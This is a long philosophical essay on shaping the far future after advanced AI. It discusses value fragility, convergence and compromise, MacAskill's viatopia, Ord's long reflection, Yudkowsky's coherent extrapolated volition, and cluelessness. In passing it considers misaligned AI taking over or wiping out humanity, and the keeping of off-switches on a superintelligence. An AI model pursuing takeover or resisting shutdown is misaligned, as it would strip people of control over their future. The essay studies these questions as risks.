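Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that unless the goals shaping the future inherit human morality reliably and in detail, the future will contain "almost nothing of worth". An AI with every human value except a dislike of repetition might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Another might pursue the feeling of having made a discovery without ever discovering anything. Yudkowsky thinks there is more than one value whose omission alone could ruin the future, but not that every omission would.

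Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, takes value fragility to be the claim that slightly different value systems lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. The optimisation condition matters because two neighbours who disagree a little about how much novelty life needs can get along well, but the same disagreement could become enormous if each could redesign a galaxy.

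The post *On the fragility of values* replies that values are fragile mainly while someone is trying to define them. An AI with the complete set of human values and an additional, irrelevant goal could still produce a good world. According to a response to the post, things can also appear in large quantities without anyone maximising them, as carbon dioxide does. But carbon dioxide is a by-product, and a value left out of the AI's goals is safe only if it happens to be a by-product of what the AI does pursue.

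Yudkowsky worries mostly about machines that lack part of human morality. If they inherit all of it, he is content with a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that even people with ordinary human values could lose most of the future's value by mistake, because those values don't settle how many people there should be or what digital minds deserve. On their view, giving AI human values would leave much of the problem unsolved.

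### Could people converge on the right values?

People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse consider whether people might aim at a near-best future in the same way.

The most hopeful possibility is that most people with power come to hold the right values and act on them. People already agree about the importance of health and freedom, and many societies have abolished slavery and given women the vote. Superintelligent advisers could help each person think through moral questions more thoroughly than any philosopher has. People might also become so rich that they run out of things to buy for themselves and spend the rest on doing good. A surprising number of people who read drafts of this argument thought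 that under good conditions even a world dictator would eventually work out what is right and do it.

The authors doubt that a good future is likely. People who disagree about what health is for can still agree on promoting it, because it is useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone is healthy, they may want different things. Similarly, two people who walk ten metres from the same spot in different directions are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart. Much past progress also came from victims who could protest and strike. Chickens can't do that, and manufacturers could design digital minds that never want to.

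The evidence that wealth makes people altruistic is weak. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. This figure doesn't include money that some of them intend to give away later.

Philosophers also disagree about whether there are objective moral truths. If there are, superintelligent advisers might discover them, but the truths could be so alien that people would refuse to act on them or prefer not to hear them. If there are none, it's hard to see what would lead everyone to the same moral views. Even two committed utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best, and on a linear view each would then regard the other's ideal future as mostly wasted.

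Convergence therefore requires something that leads very different minds to the same values, and people who want to do what is right even when it isn't what they expected. It also has to happen before anyone locks in an arrangement that rules out the best futures. The authors think these conditions are unlikely to all be met.

### Could different groups compromise?

Compromise requires much less agreement. A minority with the right values, perhaps as small as one person in a million, could trade with everyone else. Such a trade could produce the stratified utopia, which divides the cosmos by distance.

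Such a trade works well when most people are easy to satisfy. If ten equally powerful groups each want every galaxy for a different purpose, each can expect about a tenth. They can do better if one use satisfies several of them. For example, a group that values bliss and a group that values wisdom could create beings that have both. But if each group's ideal is very specific, a combination may give none of them much of what they want.

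Compromise also depends on who holds power and when they bargain. If a handful of people control everything, it may be that none of them holds the right values. If people wait to bargain until they are immensely rich, they may already have every comfort and want more galaxies instead, which makes them much harder to persuade to compromise.

Threats could ruin the arrangement. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless animal lovers hand over their resources. If suffering weighs a hundred times as much as the happiness that the same resources could produce, using 1% of all resources to carry out such threats would cancel the good from the other 99%. Forethought says it hasn't looked into threats in much depth, so this is a large gap in the case for optimism.

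MacAskill put F below 1% in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He first moved towards 10% because of the arguments for convergence and compromise, then came down slightly, to between 5% and 10%, after further analysis. These estimates are judgements, and the essays don't calculate them.

### Is a decent future good enough?

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a reader objects to treating the best future as an island that humanity is trying to reach. *Better Futures* itself predicts that people will miss it, so the reader would rather improve society in ways that help it keep getting better. Moorhouse concedes elsewhere in the thread that measuring futures against the best one can make them sound bleaker than they are. A future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best could still contain more joy and freedom than all of history so far.

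This is a strong objection for someone deciding whether to risk extinction, because few people would gamble a decent future on a small chance of a perfect one, and a decent future is much easier to describe. The objection is weaker when a decision is permanent. If the first settlers of space divide it up permanently, people in a decent future can't move on to a better one. So a rough description may be enough as long as it leaves room for improvement, which is also the idea behind MacAskill's viatopia.

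Even a decent future is not assured. One commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* points out that survival could be bad overall if most wild animals or digital minds have miserable lives. MacAskill replies that wild animals would be a tiny share of the future population, because the sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth and digital minds could use it. That makes the lives of digital minds matter more, and nobody yet knows how to tell whether one is happy.

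### Can anyone rank futures in advance?

Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* (2026) criticises MacAskill for assuming that a theorist can work out which future is best. It argues that people discover what is worth wanting by living in different ways and arguing about the results, and that those who will make the most important discoveries haven't been born. The critique concerns MacAskill's newer theory of population ethics, presented in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026). On this theory, as the Cosmos Institute explains, extra copies of similar lives add less and less value. A universe filled with endless copies of one ideal life could be the best possible future on the total view, but would be a poor one on this theory.

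MacAskill can accept part of this criticism, since he agrees that people have almost no idea what the best futures would look like. The institute also grants that some futures are much better than others. But the criticism is a serious problem for any precise estimate of F, which requires saying how much better some futures are than others.

Estimates of S and F may also rely on different definitions of survival. Forethought counts humanity as having failed to survive if something practically guarantees a future whose value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. On a linear view, that would include a common-sense utopia of a hundred billion happy people who could never leave the solar system. Forecasters who give humanity a good chance of surviving the century would presumably count that utopia as survival, so it is risky to combine their estimate of S with an estimate of F from a linear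 theory.

### Can anyone predictably improve the far future?

Even if most surviving futures fall far short, people may be unable to do much about it. Another essay in the series argues that decisions made this century could last for millions of years. For example, rulers might program their values into AI systthat nobody can overthrow, or settlers might hold star systems that are easy to defend. Brobin (2026), in *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, notes that the essay also claims such actions would predictably change the expected value of the future, but finds no argument for this.

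People can use long-lasting effects to improve the future only if they can tell which effects are good. For example, legal rights for digital minds might prevent an enormous moral catastrophe or leave humans powerless. One commenter on the launch post suggests that preventing extinction is often among the most reliable ways to improve the future, which would reduce the advantage that MacAskill's model gives to raising F, the value of the future if humanity survives.

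Forethought accepts that if the case for working on F fails, it probably fails here, but replies that such work can still have a very high expected value after a 90% discount for uncertainty. That discount would reduce MacAskill's ratio of 36 to 3.6. This is a good answer if the work merely tends to be ineffective, but it fails if people can't tell whether they are making the future better or worse, because the expected benefit could then be zero or negative however large the problem is. It seems fairly safe to assume that preventing a permanent dictatorship would improve the future, but not that trying to choose the right population for the galaxy would.

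## Can we steer towards a good future without describing it?

The main reply to the premise that nobody has specified a good future is that people can specify a good position from which to choose one, and try to reach it first.

Proposals of this kind differ in who would choose the future. MacAskill's viatopia leaves this open. Many generations of people would choose under the long reflection, while under Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition a superintelligence would choose by predicting what people would want.

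### Viatopia

"Viatopia" means "by way of this place". MacAskill's *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) compares humanity to adventurers lost in the wilderness. They may not know where they should end up, but they know that climbing to higher ground will let them see the terrain.

MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. One is utopianism, which means deciding what an ideal society looks like and building towards it. He objects that utopias age badly, as More's and Bellamy's have. A utopian with a superintelligence might program it with their favourite moral theory and give it control of the world.

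The philosopher Karl Popper recommended the opposite, which is to ignore the big picture and fix the most urgent problems one at a time. He called this piecemeal engineering, and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls it protopianism. MacAskill sees a lot in its favour, but thinks it will fail when superintelligence arrives, because many huge problems will come at once and someone will have to decide which matter most. A piecemeal reformer might rush to use AI against disease and poverty, which are visible and which it could soon relieve, and give too little weight to the risk of a permanent dictatorship because it is only a possibility.

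This is a little unfair to piecemeal reformers. Governments already build flood defences and stockpile vaccines against outbreaks that may never happen, without any picture of an ideal society. The difference is that MacAskill would give up some near-term benefits to keep later choices open, even when he foresees no particular disaster.

MacAskill borrows from John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", which rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. He suggests that a viatopia would contain equivalents for a whole society: material abundance, scientific knowledge and technology, the ability to avoid war, the ability to gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds that, to help a society steer, many futures should remain possible, people should be able and willing to reflect on their values, better arguments should tend to win, and collective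 decisions should give people as much as possible of what they value. These arrangements should also be hard to overturn.

In an 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin asked MacAskill whether viatopia was a vacuous idea, since it seems to say only that people should get somewhere good on the way to somewhere better. MacAskill replied that he meant it as a framework for organising people's thinking, and that the questions it raises matter more than his current answers. These questions include how widely people should share power, whether AIs should have any, which big decisions can wait, and whether society should make those decisions by voting or through markets. Until someone answers them, viatopia is too incomplete for anyone to aim for.

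### The long reflection

The long reflection, an older idea, is one version of viatopia. The philosopher Toby Ord describes it in *The Precipice* (2020), in passages that the Overcoming Bias post *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* quotes at length. Humanity would first reach existential security, where existential risk is low and stays low. It would then reflect on what it truly wants before setting out to achieve its potential.

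Security comes first because people usually manage risks by trial and error, which doesn't work if the first error is fatal. Ord thinks security will require institutions that can foresee new dangers and act quickly, often with the cooperation of most or all countries. The reflection that follows would need to give people enough confidence in their broad aims, though not a complete moral theory, before they take each bold step that might be irreversible, such as genetically improving human biology.

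*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects MacAskill's early remarks, which were more ambitious. He imagined cutting the risk of extinction to basically zero and then having perhaps ten billion people debate what is valuable for 10,000 years before anyone settled the stars. On another occasion he suggested a million years. If humanity lasts a billion years, spending 10,000 of them on this debate is like spending only seven hours of an 80-year life choosing a career.

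AIs would help by offering arguments and perhaps creating new experiences that people could learn from. But people would make the judgements themselves, or hand them over very gradually. MacAskill thought it would be reckless to tell obedient AIs to find out what is right and then do it.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a superintelligence that acts on people's considered wishes where these agree. This is closer to what MacAskill warns against, though it includes safeguards.

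Yudkowsky introduces the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Anyone who knew this would say that Fred really wants box B. Yudkowsky calls the choice of box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. In other cases, correcting a factual mistake isn't enough to work out someone's volition. If Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but wishes he were free of hatred and would be horrified by the decision if he were, then the killing is not part of his volition.

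The AI would extend this to everyone. It would estimate what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the person they wish to be. It would also model how people would influence one another as they matured. Then it would look for agreement rather than a majority, so a weak and confused preference held by 60% of people could lose to a strong and settled one held by 10%.

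Yudkowsky names three things that should make the AI less willing to act on a prediction of what a person would want. Spread means the person's future wishes are unpredictable. Muddle means those wishes contradict each other, as when someone would complain about getting a banana and also about not getting one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as they are now.

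All three should weaken a "yes" much faster than a "no". Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant, wiser selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. That is a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

If the predictions become too chaotic, the AI must leave the problem open instead of guessing, and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may not want anything coherent, in which case the attempt should "fail visibly and safely".

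That protects people from an AI that invents an agreement where there is none, but not from one that confidently predicts the wrong agreement, because nothing would then look like a failure. Yudkowsky considers appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But he expects that even a good future would horrify people today, much as the America of 2000 would have horrified most Americans in 1800, so the Judge would have to distinguish that reaction from justified horror.

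He didn't intend the system to run the world for ever. It would provide "emergency first aid", and it could be rewritten or replaced in line with people's extrapolated wishes.

### Can people secure safety before making the big decisions?

One problem with waypoint futures is that becoming safe may require the decisions people want to postpone. This problem is most serious for Ord's sequence, which puts security before reflection. EA Forum's *Long reflection* cites critics who expect that achieving security will require irreversible decisions about global government, space settlement and the enhancement of human minds.

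If any small team with cheap equipment could make a pathogen capable of killing everyone, somebody would have to monitor every laboratory on Earth to keep the risk near zero for 10,000 years. Somebody would also have to choose who does the monitoring, which AI systems they use and who may overrule them. If people concluded after 300 years of reflection that this was a terrible way to organise the world, it might by then be impossible for anyone to change it.

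Ord is wary of a single world government because it could become totalitarian or lock in bad values. He suggests only the minimum of binding international constraints needed to stop one or two countries from jeopardising everyone's future. That minimum might be a treaty with inspections if technology lets only a few governments cause a global catastrophe, but if it lets any small team do so, the minimum might be close to the world government he wants to avoid.

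Another way to soften the paradox is to make the early decisions expire. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless renewed, and cites Thomas Jefferson's view that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years. Its modern example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. The founding countries signed interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought these into force four years later. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because they knew the first terms were temporary.

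But Intelsat's members could have left and bought satellites of their own. An organisation that controlled the only superintelligence might ignore its expiry date, and nobody could make it comply. Expiry dates therefore work best while other parties still have some power, so people would also have to preserve a balance of power.

Viatopia faces a milder version of the paradox because it has no fixed order of stages. MacAskill's list includes both low risk and open options, and people can trade one against the other as they go along. This fits the critics' conclusion that dividing the future into a safety stage and a reflection stage makes little sense. However, viatopia gives less guidance about what to do first.

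Under coherent extrapolated volition, releasing the superintelligence is the irreversible decision, and it comes before any of the reflection. Yudkowsky would let the programmers keep an off switch until a final moment, after which they would have no special role. His proposal therefore avoids the paradox only if the programmers have already learned to build a superintelligence that reliably does what they intended.

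Lukas Gloor, whose work MichaelA also quotes, points out that leaving moral questions to later generations works if careful, open-minded people end up in charge, but that in those futures most disasters have already been avoided. He expects most future suffering to come from futures where events accidentally pass a point of no return and compassionate people never get control. A plan to reflect on moral questions later would reduce that suffering only if it also made such futures less likely.

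### Who reflects, and when does it end?

Ord asks readers to imagine humanity as a single coherent agent, which makes it easy to say that "we" should reflect. A reader of Forethought's essay on viatopia objects to the word "we", arguing that if people could productively discuss where they want to go, they would already have done so. The reader therefore calls the hope of a useful consensus "an intellectual utopianism in itself".

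Yudkowsky gives the clearest answer about whose wishes count. His system would start with all the humans alive when it begins, and their extrapolated wishes would determine whether to include chimpanzees or anyone else. He admits that if 80% of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might disenfranchise the other 20%. He still refuses to add a bill of rights, because he thinks that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He also acknowledges that the programmers would not be neutral, because the "decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

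MacAskill often compares viatopia with the convention that wrote the United States constitution in 1787. The delegates agreed mostly on procedures, which later generations could use for purposes the delegates hadn't foreseen. The comparison also shows what can go wrong. No one at the convention represented enslaved people, and the constitution stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and ruled out amending that clause before then. Congress banned the imports from the first day it could, but the constitution set no end date for slavery itself, which ended only after a civil war.

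The question of when to stop is hardest for the long reflection. The economist Robin Hanson argues that the reflection might never end. He observes that irreversible change is ordinary. Many people make small choices that push in the same direction, and within a few decades the results are so widespread that undoing them would be enormously expensive. For example, nobody decided all at once to build a world around cars. To prevent all such change for centuries, an authority would have to interfere far more than it would to prevent nuclear war or pandemics.

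Hanson also argues that people living under a long reflection would get used to a static world of discussion, and that many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could veto the end. Hanson quotes Stocker, who similarly asks in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* why people would ever want to stop if they really could do philosophy together for 10,000 years.

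Defenders can reply that they don't want to freeze ordinary life. Ord asks for confidence before bold and potentially irreversible actions, so people could go on changing their cities, music and politics. But his examples of such actions include giving people the freedom to adopt a great variety of new biological forms. Hanson's criticism applies fully to restrictions on that freedom, because if millions of parents each wanted a small genetic improvement for their child, the authority would have to refuse them, possibly for centuries.

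A defender could restrict the ban to steps that nobody could reverse, such as launching probes that claim distant galaxies. This is a much better proposal, and a less intrusive authority could enforce it. But it wouldn't stop values from drifting through the gradual changes that Hanson describes, so the people who finally decide might be very different from those who set up the reflection. Some defenders will think this is fine, since reflection ought to change people.

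An endless discussion is probably better than extinction or dictatorship, but an authority strong enough to keep the world from changing for centuries could itself become a dictatorship. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that restricting physical progress could undermine people's rationality and capacity for moral progress, which would defeat the purpose of waiting.

Yudkowsky ran into the problem of lock-in while he was still writing. If every change requires broad agreement, the programmers' first draft stays in place by default, however bad it is. He concluded that a strong enough majority might need the power to rewrite the starting rules entirely, so he moved his own rules about agreement and vetoes out of the core of the system and made them features that people might choose later. But he couldn't make bad starting rules easier to replace without also weakening people's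 protection against bad changes.

### Can anyone afford to wait?

A society that pauses to reflect on its future may be overtaken by one that doesn't. If the United States slowed its AI development, China could speed up and overtake it, or the reverse. Forethought calls this a prisoner's dilemma but is somewhat hopeful about it. An economy that doubled every six months would threaten whoever was in power, so leaders in both countries should want to avoid one. Spies would probably notice if either side started to race, so each side could respond to the other, and cooperation is easier in repeated games like this. These arguments support a slowdown of years, but they give little reason to expect that reflection could last 10,000 years, because a single group that left to settle the galaxy in that time could end it for everyone.

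Aiming for viatopia requires the least delay, since people could work towards it while AI development continues. They might still run out of time if companies make irreversible changes before the public has agreed on anything, as another of Forethought's readers fears.

Coherent extrapolated volition doesn't require society to pause, because the AI does the reflecting. In 2004 Yudkowsky assumed instead that a careful team would finish before anyone else built a self-improving AI. He also tried to give rival teams less to fight over. He imagined devout terrorists building a superintelligence and asked what advice he would want them to follow. He would want them to doubt their own judgement and base the system on all of humanity, and they would want the same from him. Each side could accept this arrangement because each expects that everyone would agree with it if they were wiser. But neither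 would have much reason to trust the other to program the AI honestly.

### Is the waypoint itself a specification?

A list of the features of a good waypoint is itself a description, and it could be wrong. MacAskill's list is not completely neutral, though it looks that way because its items are useful for so many purposes. For example, a religious community that believes wealth corrupts people has no use for material abundance, and it may not want its children to treat the faith as one hypothesis among many.

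In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill wrote that if lock-in will happen either way, people should push for values that are open-minded and "morally exploratory". Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes this passage and complains that paying too little attention to conscience makes him politically obtuse. That is a fair worry about any waypoint that asks everyone to hold their deepest commitments provisionally, because many people would experience this as a demand to give them up.

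If some of the best futures require an early commitment, a society that keeps its options open will miss them. MacAskill's example of keeping options open is a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do and gets a good general education. This is sensible for most teenagers, but not for one who would have been happiest as a ballet dancer, because dancers have to commit long before they can know that dancing is right for them.

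A waypoint still makes fewer claims about how people should live than a detailed utopia does, and a society that has reached a good waypoint can more easily notice which of those claims were false. One of Forethought's readers would go further and aim for viatopia "all the way down", so that no society ever regards its answer as final. The waypoint would then be permanent, which makes it a destination, and people would need a reason to think it is a good one.

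### A worked case: how much power to concentrate

Items on the list can also conflict, most clearly over how widely power should be shared. If many groups could build a dangerous superintelligence or a biological weapon, the surest way to keep the risk of catastrophe low is to let very few of them try. But if very few people hold power, fewer futures remain possible, and there is less open debate about which to choose.

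MacAskill favours distributing power widely, though he says that many people who worry about existential risk favour concentrating it intensely, and he calls their view "not insane". He thinks that any single ruler would probably have the wrong values and be unlikely to correct them, because people improve their values partly by arguing with equals. He adds that people who win absolute power tend to be worse than average, and gives Stalin, Hitler and Mao as examples.

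Some invented numbers show how the two goods trade off. Suppose each separate project to build superintelligence has a 2% chance of causing extinction, so that with five projects the risk is nearly 10%. Suppose also that a government in sole control of superintelligence has a 20% chance of becoming a permanent dictatorship, whereas five rival projects would keep one another in check.

If a permanent dictatorship is as bad as extinction, a single national project has an expected loss of about 22% of the future's value, compared with about 10% for the five rivals. If a dictatorship is only a quarter as bad as extinction, the single project's expected loss falls to about 7%, and it becomes the better choice. Two people could therefore accept MacAskill's whole list and all these probabilities and still disagree about what to do. To settle it, they would have to judge how good or bad life under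 a stable dictatorship would be, which is part of the moral knowledge they hoped to acquire after reaching the waypoint.

It may be possible to avoid the choice by having several governments share control of one project, so that there is only one source of danger and no single ruler. If each of five democracies independently had a 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that all five would is about 0.03%. MacAskill and his colleagues have tried to design such a project. MacAskill argues that the partners would write an AI constitution that makes the system refuse to help any of their leaders seize power at home.

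This calculation assumes that the five governments would fall independently. If they all face the same temptation from the same technology, they may fall together, and the chance of all five falling could be as high as 20% again. Even if they are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one falls, and if that one has the data centres on its territory, it might not need the others' consent. The partners would also have to stop everyone else from building a competitor. When Wiblin (2026) told MacAskill that some readers found the plan dystopian for that reason, MacAskill conceded "a huge tension" with his opposition to concentrated power. He defended the plan mainly as safer than the alternative he expects, a project run by the United States alone.

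### Delay or careful development?

All three proposals weaken the claim that people need to describe a good future before they have anything to aim at. None of them shows that building superintelligence now is safe, and supporters of very different policies can use them.

MacAskill opposes a pause in AI development today. He told 80,000 Hours that the few companies at the frontier are surprisingly sensible, and that a pause would let less careful ones catch up while everyone stockpiled chips. He would rather slow down or pause when AI reaches roughly human level and begins to automate AI research, because AIs could then help with safety work and researchers could study the generation just before the most dangerous one. He would also like countries to hold an international convention at that point about what to do next.

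*The Long (Self-)Correction* starts from the same ignorance but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that humans are not ready to build powerful AI at all, because they have no workable moral framework, are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and don't realise how bad they are. Correcting these flaws would take a long time and might not succeed. On this view, even well-behaved AIs that sincerely helped people think would not be enough.

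In 2004, Yudkowsky was planning for his own institute to build a superintelligence, and he wrote about what it should do if he succeeded. He now wants a global ban on developing it. In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), Malo Bourgon, the institute's chief executive, discussed the case for a treaty. Even in 2004, Yudkowsky thought that choosing a goal for the AI was only moderately hard, and that the hardest problem was designing an AI that would pursue any chosen goal without wiping out humanity. He thinks nobody today knows how to do that.

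## Can anyone know in advance that a path leads somewhere good?

People who aim for a good position instead of a finished utopia still need to know which path leads to that position. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) argues that nobody can know in advance whether a radical new technology will lead somewhere good, and that society should go ahead with AI anyway.

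Cowen's main examples are printing and fire. Nobody in Gutenberg's time had any real idea what the printing press would do. It helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, but it also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, and Cowen suggests it contributed to the religious wars of the seventeenth century. He thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have it. A cautious ancestor could have objected that fire might burn everything and kill everyone, but humanity would have lost a great deal if it had given up fire for that reason.

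Cowen concludes that the right attitude to AI is "radical agnosticism". In his view, every specific long-run outcome is improbable, including extinction, so an argument that singles out extinction shouldn't impress anyone much. He also distrusts how people argue themselves into expecting disaster. Destroying things is easier than creating them, so it is easy to tell a story about destruction and hard to describe how a complicated future would work. He therefore expects people who reason about the future from scratch to become more pessimistic the longer they talk.

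An obvious objection is that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. Cowen answers that people can't stay on the ground, because they will face upheaval with or without AI, and with AI they at least get something in return. Most living Americans have known only American dominance and no truly radical technological change. He expects radical technological change to come whatever anyone does, and perhaps the end of American dominance too.

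### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that something will be fine because nobody has any idea how it will go. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. People couldn't predict what would happen next, and they wouldn't find that uncertainty reassuring.

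When you estimate a probability by counting possibilities, the answer depends on how finely you divide them. Someone might list a hundred things the aliens could want, from buying uranium to making converts, and conclude that the chance of their killing everyone is 1%, but a list divided differently could give a different figure. *Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) gives a simpler case. If you know only that someone is about to take a book with a single-coloured cover from a shelf, you could say the chance that it is red is one half, because it is either red or not, or you could count ten colours and say one tenth.

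Alexander's own rule for total ignorance has the same problem. He would give 50% to a statement he knows nothing about, such as "bloxors are greeblic". Applied to AI, that rule would give 50% each to human extinction, a golden age and a world much like today's, which adds up to 150%. But he doesn't rely on the rule for AI. He put the risk of extinction at 33% after thinking about the arguments, and he complains that Cowen calls it a "distant possibility" without giving a number.

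Past frequencies don't settle the matter either, because the estimated risk depends on which past events are counted. Alexander gives two examples. Humanity has made perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none of them killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. But on about a dozen occasions a species of early human gave rise to a more intelligent one, and each time the newcomer wiped out its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100%. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a frequency from a short record, adds one imaginary case of each outcome. It gives 1/102, or about 1%, for the inventions and 13/14, or about 93%, for the species.

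Neither comparison is very good. Some early humans evolved into their successors rather than being killed by them. The record of inventions has a subtler flaw, because if a past invention had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it. To choose between the two records, people have to decide whether advanced AI is more like a printing press or a new species, which is most of what they disagreed about in the first place.

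### What survives of Cowen's view

Cowen has good reason to doubt long chains of reasoning, such as the "nine-part argument" for doom that he mocks. If each of nine independent steps is 90% likely, the whole chain is only 39% likely, and at 80% a step it is 13%. The same problem applies to hopes that depend on several conditions. If a good outcome requires engineers to control the AI, guards to stop thieves from stealing it and politicians to resist using it to seize power, those probabilities multiply too.

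Each specific outcome of advanced AI is unlikely, but extinction is a category that includes many specific outcomes. Any given raffle ticket will probably lose, yet one of them has to win. The risk from AI likewise depends on how many of the possible outcomes are bad.

Cowen's remark about destruction and creation is harder to assess, because it describes the world as well as the way people talk. There are many more ways to break a watch than to repair it. If AI changes the world in directions nobody chose, the same asymmetry makes ruin more likely, and people who find ruin easy to imagine are not making a mistake. Cowen's argument works only if the ease of imagining ruin is misleading. Sometimes it is, because markets, courts and ordinary tinkering correct many errors in ways nobody could have described beforehand. Whether he is right about AI depends on whether those corrections would still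 work.

Cowen's agnosticism also counts against his own forecasts, because if nobody can foresee even the medium-term results of a radical technology, he can't either. Yet he expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, thinks it can help with other existential risks, and hopes it will prolong American dominance. Alexander's charge isn't entirely fair, however, because Cowen never infers from ignorance alone that things will be fine. He relies on the claim that safety isn't available, which Alexander doesn't answer in his post. But even if a calm period has ended, we can't conclude from that how fast to go in the next one.

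### When unknown effects cancel out

Philosophers call the general version of this problem cluelessness. We are clueless about an act when we can't tell whether its long-run effects are good or bad on balance. James Lenman used this in 2000 as an objection to consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong because of its consequences. *The Cluelessness Objection* gives the example of a doctor who saves the life of a pregnant woman whose descendants, centuries later, include Hitler.

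Greaves shows that even trivial acts have far-reaching effects. If you help an old lady across the road, you delay her, yourself and other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and the delay changes which child they conceive. Everything that child and their descendants do then follows from your decision.

The good and bad effects almost never cancel out. Suppose that helping the old lady does one unit of good, and that 10,000 later effects each add or subtract one unit at random. These later effects will typically add up to about 80 units of good or harm, far more than the good deed itself. The chance that helping leaves the world better off is about 50.4%.

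Greaves argues that this shouldn't bother anyone deciding what to do. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which leaving her at the kerb does. The unknown effects therefore cancel in expectation, even though they won't in reality, and the expected value of helping is still one unit. This argument gives two possibilities equal probability when the evidence favours neither, a principle Lenman rejects. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a reply to Lenman that shares his paper's title, argues that no such principle is needed. On its view, saving a child is worth one life in expectation, and our ignorance of the distant future gives no reason against it.

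The method fails when people have real but conflicting reasons to expect large effects. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. The nets save children, which changes the size of the population for generations. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments concern different things, such as innovation and pollution, so they don't cancel out as the stories about the old lady do, and there is no agreed way to weigh them.

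Deploying advanced AI is like the bednet case. People who favour it point to cures and to protection against other dangers, while people who oppose it point to a loss of human control and to lock-in. Swapping "deploy" and "abstain" in these arguments would not produce equally plausible ones. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves cannot separate the two kinds of case as she does, and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

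### How neither choice can be better

Greaves models such cases by giving a person a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The set contains every estimate that the evidence doesn't rule out. One option is clearly better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every estimate in the set.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a good long-run future is 50% if nobody deploys advanced AI, and that the evidence is compatible with any chance from 30% to 70% if people do. Suppose also that all good futures are equally good and all bad ones equally bad. People should then deploy if the chance is 70% and abstain if it is 30%. Since the evidence is compatible with both, neither choice is better.

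The two choices aren't equally good either. If they were, any small improvement to one would make it better than the other. Suppose a new safety technique raises the chance of a good future after deployment by one percentage point. The range is now 31% to 71%, which still includes figures above and below 50%, so deployment is still not better. The technique would have to add more than 20 points to make it better. Likewise, a treaty that raised the chance of a good future without AI from 50% to 51% would not make abstaining better.

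This makes cluelessness different from an ordinary tie. A person can choose between two identical slices of cake without hesitating, but deciding whether to deploy advanced AI is uncomfortable. Greaves considers several rules for choosing when the estimates disagree. One permits any option that no alternative beats on every estimate, so it would permit both deploying and abstaining. Her preferred explanation of the discomfort is that there is no definite fact about whether either choice is permissible.

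A rule such as maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, could settle the choice, but it adds a principle of caution that has to be defended separately. A commenter on a recent post about cluelessness instead insists on one best guess, citing the philosopher Adam Elga's argument that probabilities should be sharp. Someone who settled on 52% for deployment in the example above would have an answer, but they would have to explain why they chose 52% over 48%, since the whole decision depends on that choice.

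### Possibilities that nobody has thought of

Assigning probabilities, whether sharp or vague, requires a list of things that might happen. In a series of essays in 2025, Anthony DiGiovanni argued that people who want to improve the whole long-run future don't have an adequate list, and he restated the argument in *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni 2026). He calls this problem unawareness, and it has two parts. First, the outcomes people can name are too coarse to evaluate. "Misaligned AIs take over", for instance, could mean a nearly empty universe or one full of suffering. Second, there are outcomes nobody has conceived of.

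Assuming that the unimagined effects cancel out doesn't help. DiGiovanni argues that discovering a new consideration should change people's view of what else might be missing, which breaks the symmetry. He adds that people who try to improve the far future have a history of finding considerations that turn a good-looking plan into a bad one. An example from AI safety is the method of training AI with human feedback, which Christiano invented while leading alignment work at OpenAI, according to Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*. The method made chatbots better behaved, but it also made them much more useful as products, which attracted money to the race to build stronger ones. People still argue about whether it reduced the danger overall.

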